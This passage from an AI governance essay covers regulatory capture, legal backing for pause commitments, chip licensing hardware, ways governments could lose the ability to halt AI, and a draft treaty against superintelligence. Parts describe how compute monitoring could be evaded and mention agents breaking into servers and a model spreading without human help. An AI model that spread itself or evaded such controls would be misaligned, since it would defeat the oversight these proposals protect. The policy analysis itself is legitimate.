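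David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, makes the related charge of regulatory capture. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation, while companies making many small, specialised models can't. If complying cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales, but 40% from one with $50 million. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks also called Amodei's proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and expected models to wait a long time for its approval. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the proposal to a drug company designing an approval process so costly that cheap generic copies never reach the market.

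The charge that regulation favours large companies is strong when a rule requires something they already do. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this point about September's White House accord, which states that it "may make sense" to turn its measures into law. Every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so such a law would change little for them, while smaller developers would have to set all of these up.

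The usual reply is that lawmakers can exempt small companies, as the Frontier Act would. This protects most start-ups, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models, and there will probably be more of those over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expected any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to build today would cost about $5 million in two years. If the law covered every model with that capability, it would soon reach companies that can't afford to comply. It would be better to exempt clearly harmless models and have the government pay to test small developers' other models.

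Some of the proposals would also hurt the companies asking for them. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait, for example, would mostly slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. A licence with expensive paperwork would do much more to protect the leaders from competition, so officials should be more sceptical of a company that asks for one.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. He competes with those companies, but his objection is sound. It supports making the rules in public, where small developers can challenge them, but it doesn't show that there should be no rules. A company that wants a rule for selfish reasons can still be right that the public needs it.

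### Giving a promise legal force

Lawmakers and companies have options between a bare promise and a complete licensing system. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests its models and decides when it must pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a pact between the companies, though one company's failed test would still restrict the others.

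The contract would need a penalty for breaking it. If each company deposited money worth 2 points in the game and lost it by racing, the deposit would work like the legal penalty. But a court might refuse to enforce the forfeit, and would almost certainly refuse if the arrangement broke antitrust law. A rich company might also decide that winning was worth losing the deposit.

An authority could instead make a company's own pause policy a condition of its licence. The company would contribute its knowledge of the model, and it could no longer drop the policy when a competitor pulled ahead. But it would also have a strong reason to write the policy vaguely. Ayobami therefore wants regulators to define the risk levels and what a company must do at each. For example, a developer that expected its model to reach the highest level before the next test would have to stop until it had adequate safeguards.

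Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed the scenarios for their own stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe downturn. After 2010 the Federal Reserve set common scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to calculate the results. An AI regulator could similarly set the trigger for a pause and let each company work out how to stop safely.

Ball proposes rewarding companies that accept oversight. A developer that met a private certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by its customers' misuse. In the game, a reward of 2 for pausing works as well as a penalty of 2 for racing, because pausing then scores 5 or 2 and racing scores 4 or 1. The legal protection would come at the expense of victims of misuse, who would lose a way to get compensation.

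A law can also be written to take effect only if promises fail. The EU's AI Act contains a mild version of this. Companies helped draft a code of practice for general-purpose models, but the Commission could impose common rules if the code wasn't ready by August 2025 or proved inadequate. The code came out in July 2025.

A similar law for pauses could leave companies free to follow their own published commitments until an independent witness found a serious breach. From then on, every frontier developer would need permission to train a more capable model. Congress would have to pass the law before any breach, because drafting one afterward could take longer than building the model. The law would also have to let the accused company challenge the finding quickly in court, while its training stayed paused.

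Applying the rule to everyone would make careful companies suffer for a competitor's breach. But it would give them a reason to report one another, and it would stop the company that broke its promise from keeping the lead while the others waited.

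## Making a halt hold across companies and countries

A law that requires frontier developers to get permission has little effect on developers in other countries. Britain may claim the right to inspect foreign AI companies, but its inspectors can't enter a data centre abroad if the host government refuses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A lasting halt therefore has to stop developers who never agreed to it, and most plans for this start with AI chips.

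### What an authority would have to see and do

An authority would have to find large clusters of chips, know what they are running, cut off their supply or power, and keep dangerous weights and methods from spreading. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that would help and rates how ready the technology for each one is. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The table gives examples of their ratings.

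| Task | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Moving chips into a few registered data centres | Chips that securely report their location |
| Know what they are running | Monitoring whole data centres; testing models; protecting whistleblowers | Auditors inside companies | Monitoring built into the chips; AI auditors |
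| Cut off supply or power | Restricting chips at the data centre; shutting chip factories | Restricting equipment and materials for making chips | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Limit weights and methods | Restricting access; limiting open releases | Protecting weights and trade secrets; banning particular research | Models that run only on approved hardware |

Fifteen of the 35 measures have no identified technical obstacle, but that doesn't mean anyone is using them. Some exist in limited form. The EU has a compute threshold, the United States controls chip exports, and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their most dangerous models. Inspecting every large data centre would require no new technology, but inspectors would need a legal right to enter.

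Stopping the production of new chips would be among the easiest measures to verify. Advanced chip factories are few and very large, so a rival country could watch them by satellite and monitor their electricity use. The halt would not affect chips already in use, so it would work best if it started early.

In an emergency, operators can cut the power to a dangerous system that is confined to data centres. For a system that has spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues can suggest only further research into measures like shutting down parts of the electricity grid or disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. These measures would do great harm, and nobody knows whether they would work.

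### A chip that stops when its licence runs out

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a way to build the permission requirement into the chips. A licence for a large training run could work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which can read all the data and instructions going in and out.
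2. A company applies for permission to train a model. If the authority agrees, it uses a secret key to sign a digital licence with an expiry date. The guarantee processors can check the signature but can't forge one.
3. During training, each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and attaches a signed receipt to the results it passes on. Adding up the receipts gives the total for the whole run, even if thousands of chips are involved.
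4. If the total reaches the threshold and there is no valid licence, the guarantee processors block further training.
5. When the licence expires, the company needs a new one. The authority can stop the run by refusing to issue it.

The authority refuses a renewal instead of sending a stop signal because the owner controls what reaches the chips and could block the signal. But with a 30-day licence, a company could carry on for up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face took three days. One-day licences would shorten this delay, but a fault in the authority's computers might then halt every training run in the world. Licences therefore suit planned halts, and cutting the power is better in an emergency.

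If an owner tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

One government could hold the signing key, or several could each hold their own. If any one signature is enough, each government can license its own companies, which does little to reassure its rivals. If every government must sign, each can veto everyone else's training. Requiring a majority of signatures avoids both problems, but a powerful country might refuse to let others outvote it.

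Much of this hasn't been built yet. Engineers would need enclosures that could resist a hostile government, and reliable ways to count operations across many chips. In April 2025 the closest existing technology, confidential computing, didn't yet support jobs spread over several AI chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but think it could take several years. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose similar licences in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) and also concede that the hardware isn't ready. Chips already sold would need new equipment, or inspectors would have to watch them.

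Even a perfect device couldn't detect whether someone searching for software flaws meant to repair or exploit them. A developer might also get around a limit by training several smaller models separately and combining them, though the result would probably be weaker than a single large model.

The power to refuse a licence is also easy to abuse. A government could switch off a critic's chips, or threaten to switch off the chips that another country's hospitals use. Petrie and colleagues suggest permanently allowing some uses, such as small clusters and approved models, even without a licence. This seems the best protection, because a hospital could keep its existing system during a political dispute. But any loophole in a permanent rule would also be permanent. The devices could instead verify what the chips had done without being able to block anything, but then they couldn't stop a developer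 that was willing to be caught.

### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should preserve the option to restrain AI, even if they don't want to do so now. He describes 15 developments that could take the option away or make it much harder to use. The table gives his view of whether each development could be reversed, and how good the evidence for it is.

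| Development | Reversible? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult | Good: smuggling continues and smaller countries own more chips, though most computing power is still in a few large data centres |
| Governments lose track of new chips | Difficult | Weak: a few factories make nearly all advanced chips |
| Owners fool the monitoring | Yes | Untested: monitoring is still at the prototype stage |
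| Developers train across many small sites | Difficult | Moderate: companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods |
| Better algorithms reduce the compute needed | Almost impossible | Strong on the direction, weak on the speed |
| New kinds of AI get round training limits | Almost impossible | Good for models that improve by reasoning for longer, speculative for anything newer |
| Restrictions on research fail | Difficult | Mostly argument |
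| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Good that nobody could verify its deletion, uncertain when it might happen |
| Its weights leak, or someone publishes them | Almost impossible | Strong that nobody could recall them |
| A model spreads and survives without human help | Almost impossible | Limited: agents have broken into servers, but this would take much more |
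| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | Moderate: investment is huge, but its political effect is uncertain |
| AI companies gain too much influence | Yes | Good that they lobby, weaker that they could prevent a halt |
| Countries refuse inspections | Yes | Plausible, though nuclear rivals have accepted them |
| Nobody punishes violations | Yes | Mostly argument |
| War or new AI powers make agreement harder | Difficult | Speculative |

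The case for stopping is strongest before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a company that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival government.

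Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes this concern more urgent. But it doesn't show that any existing model meets this definition, and Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He concludes that governments should act early. That argument could justify acting at almost any time, so it supports precautions that sacrifice little much better than it supports an immediate halt.

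Most of his recommendations are fairly cheap. Governments would track chips, require new ones to report their location, fund better monitoring and make developers report dangerous capabilities. They would also encourage small customers to rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips. Renting would keep the chips in data centres that inspectors could find, but make customers more dependent on the companies that own the chips.

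### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. Companies have already trained some fairly ordinary models above the 10²⁴ limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

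Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden clusters through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers had built monitoring that both countries trusted. Members could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, then with stronger measures to disrupt a project.

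If each H100 completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 60 such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency could do it in a month. An authority could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled government might hide both the memory and the traffic.

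Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they could quickly make compute limits ineffective on their own. Estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. At the lowest estimate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. At the highest, it would have to fall below one chip within the first year.

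This is why the draft also restricts research into more capable general AI and into methods that would undermine the monitoring. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. But watching human researchers would be much less useful if AI could do the research itself.

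A government could use the same surveillance against its opponents. Scher and colleagues argue that power would be far more concentrated without an agreement, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Their argument is reasonable if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is decades away, people would give up a lot of freedom to prevent a distant danger. An Executive Council that started with only the United States and China would also give other countries little say.

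The draft agreement could stay in force for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving AI safety problems. Its supporters acknowledge that governments don't yet want such an agreement, and they suggest starting with transparency and building up to it.

### An agency and a chip agreement

Haydn Belfield's proposals in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would let frontier development continue. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safeguards and inspects facilities. The AI agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and it would set common standards, monitor compliance and help share the benefits.

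The agency would start by checking what companies publish. It could then send coded queries to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The agency would learn nothing about the work itself, so companies could keep their secrets. Later, auditors would visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

Random checks can be effective even when they cover few chips. If a company secretly used 10% of its chips, checking 50 at random would have about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of the secretly used chips. If it used only 1%, the chance would be about 39%, and the agency would have to check roughly 300 chips for a 95% chance. This assumes that the agency knows about every chip, so the checks can't replace the search for hidden clusters.

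A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give countries a reason to cooperate, because only those whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. To verify this, officials would give each chip a unique identity in a registry, record every transfer and carry out random audits. Later chips would have built-in monitoring features.

This incentive depends on a few countries controlling the supply of AI chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, while at least six companies make each of the controlled nuclear goods. But a country that learned to make good chips could ignore the agreement. The plan also relied on American reporting rules that President Trump has since revoked. The plan is still easier to start than the draft treaty, because countries could join without giving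 up frontier AI.

### Rivals and open models

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. If closed developers stopped and open developers kept their pace, anyone could soon download a model as capable as the best closed one. Halting only closed developers would therefore gain very little time. Open developers would probably slow down too, since some train their models on closed models' answers, but this is not certain enough to rely on. The halt would have to cover open developers before they trained a dangerous model.

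A government might also sign an agreement and cheat, for the same reasons that companies race. It could hide chips at a military site and refuse inspectors on grounds of national security. The START nuclear treaties are an encouraging precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep distrust. But AI chips also have ordinary business uses, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

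Quick detection makes cheating less attractive. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 1 to a country, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a country that cheats has a 75% chance of winning and racing has a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, roughly the same as cooperating. If inspectors catch the cheating sooner and cut the chance of winning to 50%, cheating is worth only 0.68. A government that thinks winning is worth far more, or that doesn't believe in the catastrophe, would still cheat.

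### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have agreed to talk about advanced AI but not to limit it. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a separate channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents it would cover or what information the countries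 would share.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. As of 17 November, the talks were still due. Public statements hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

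VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who suggest what such a channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on when to pass on a warning. He thinks an agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.

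Even a well-run channel would not have helped during that attack, because OpenAI didn't know it was happening. A warning a week later could still stop a government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, which is a good reason to have the channel. But the channel would not give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres or check that a training run had stopped. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
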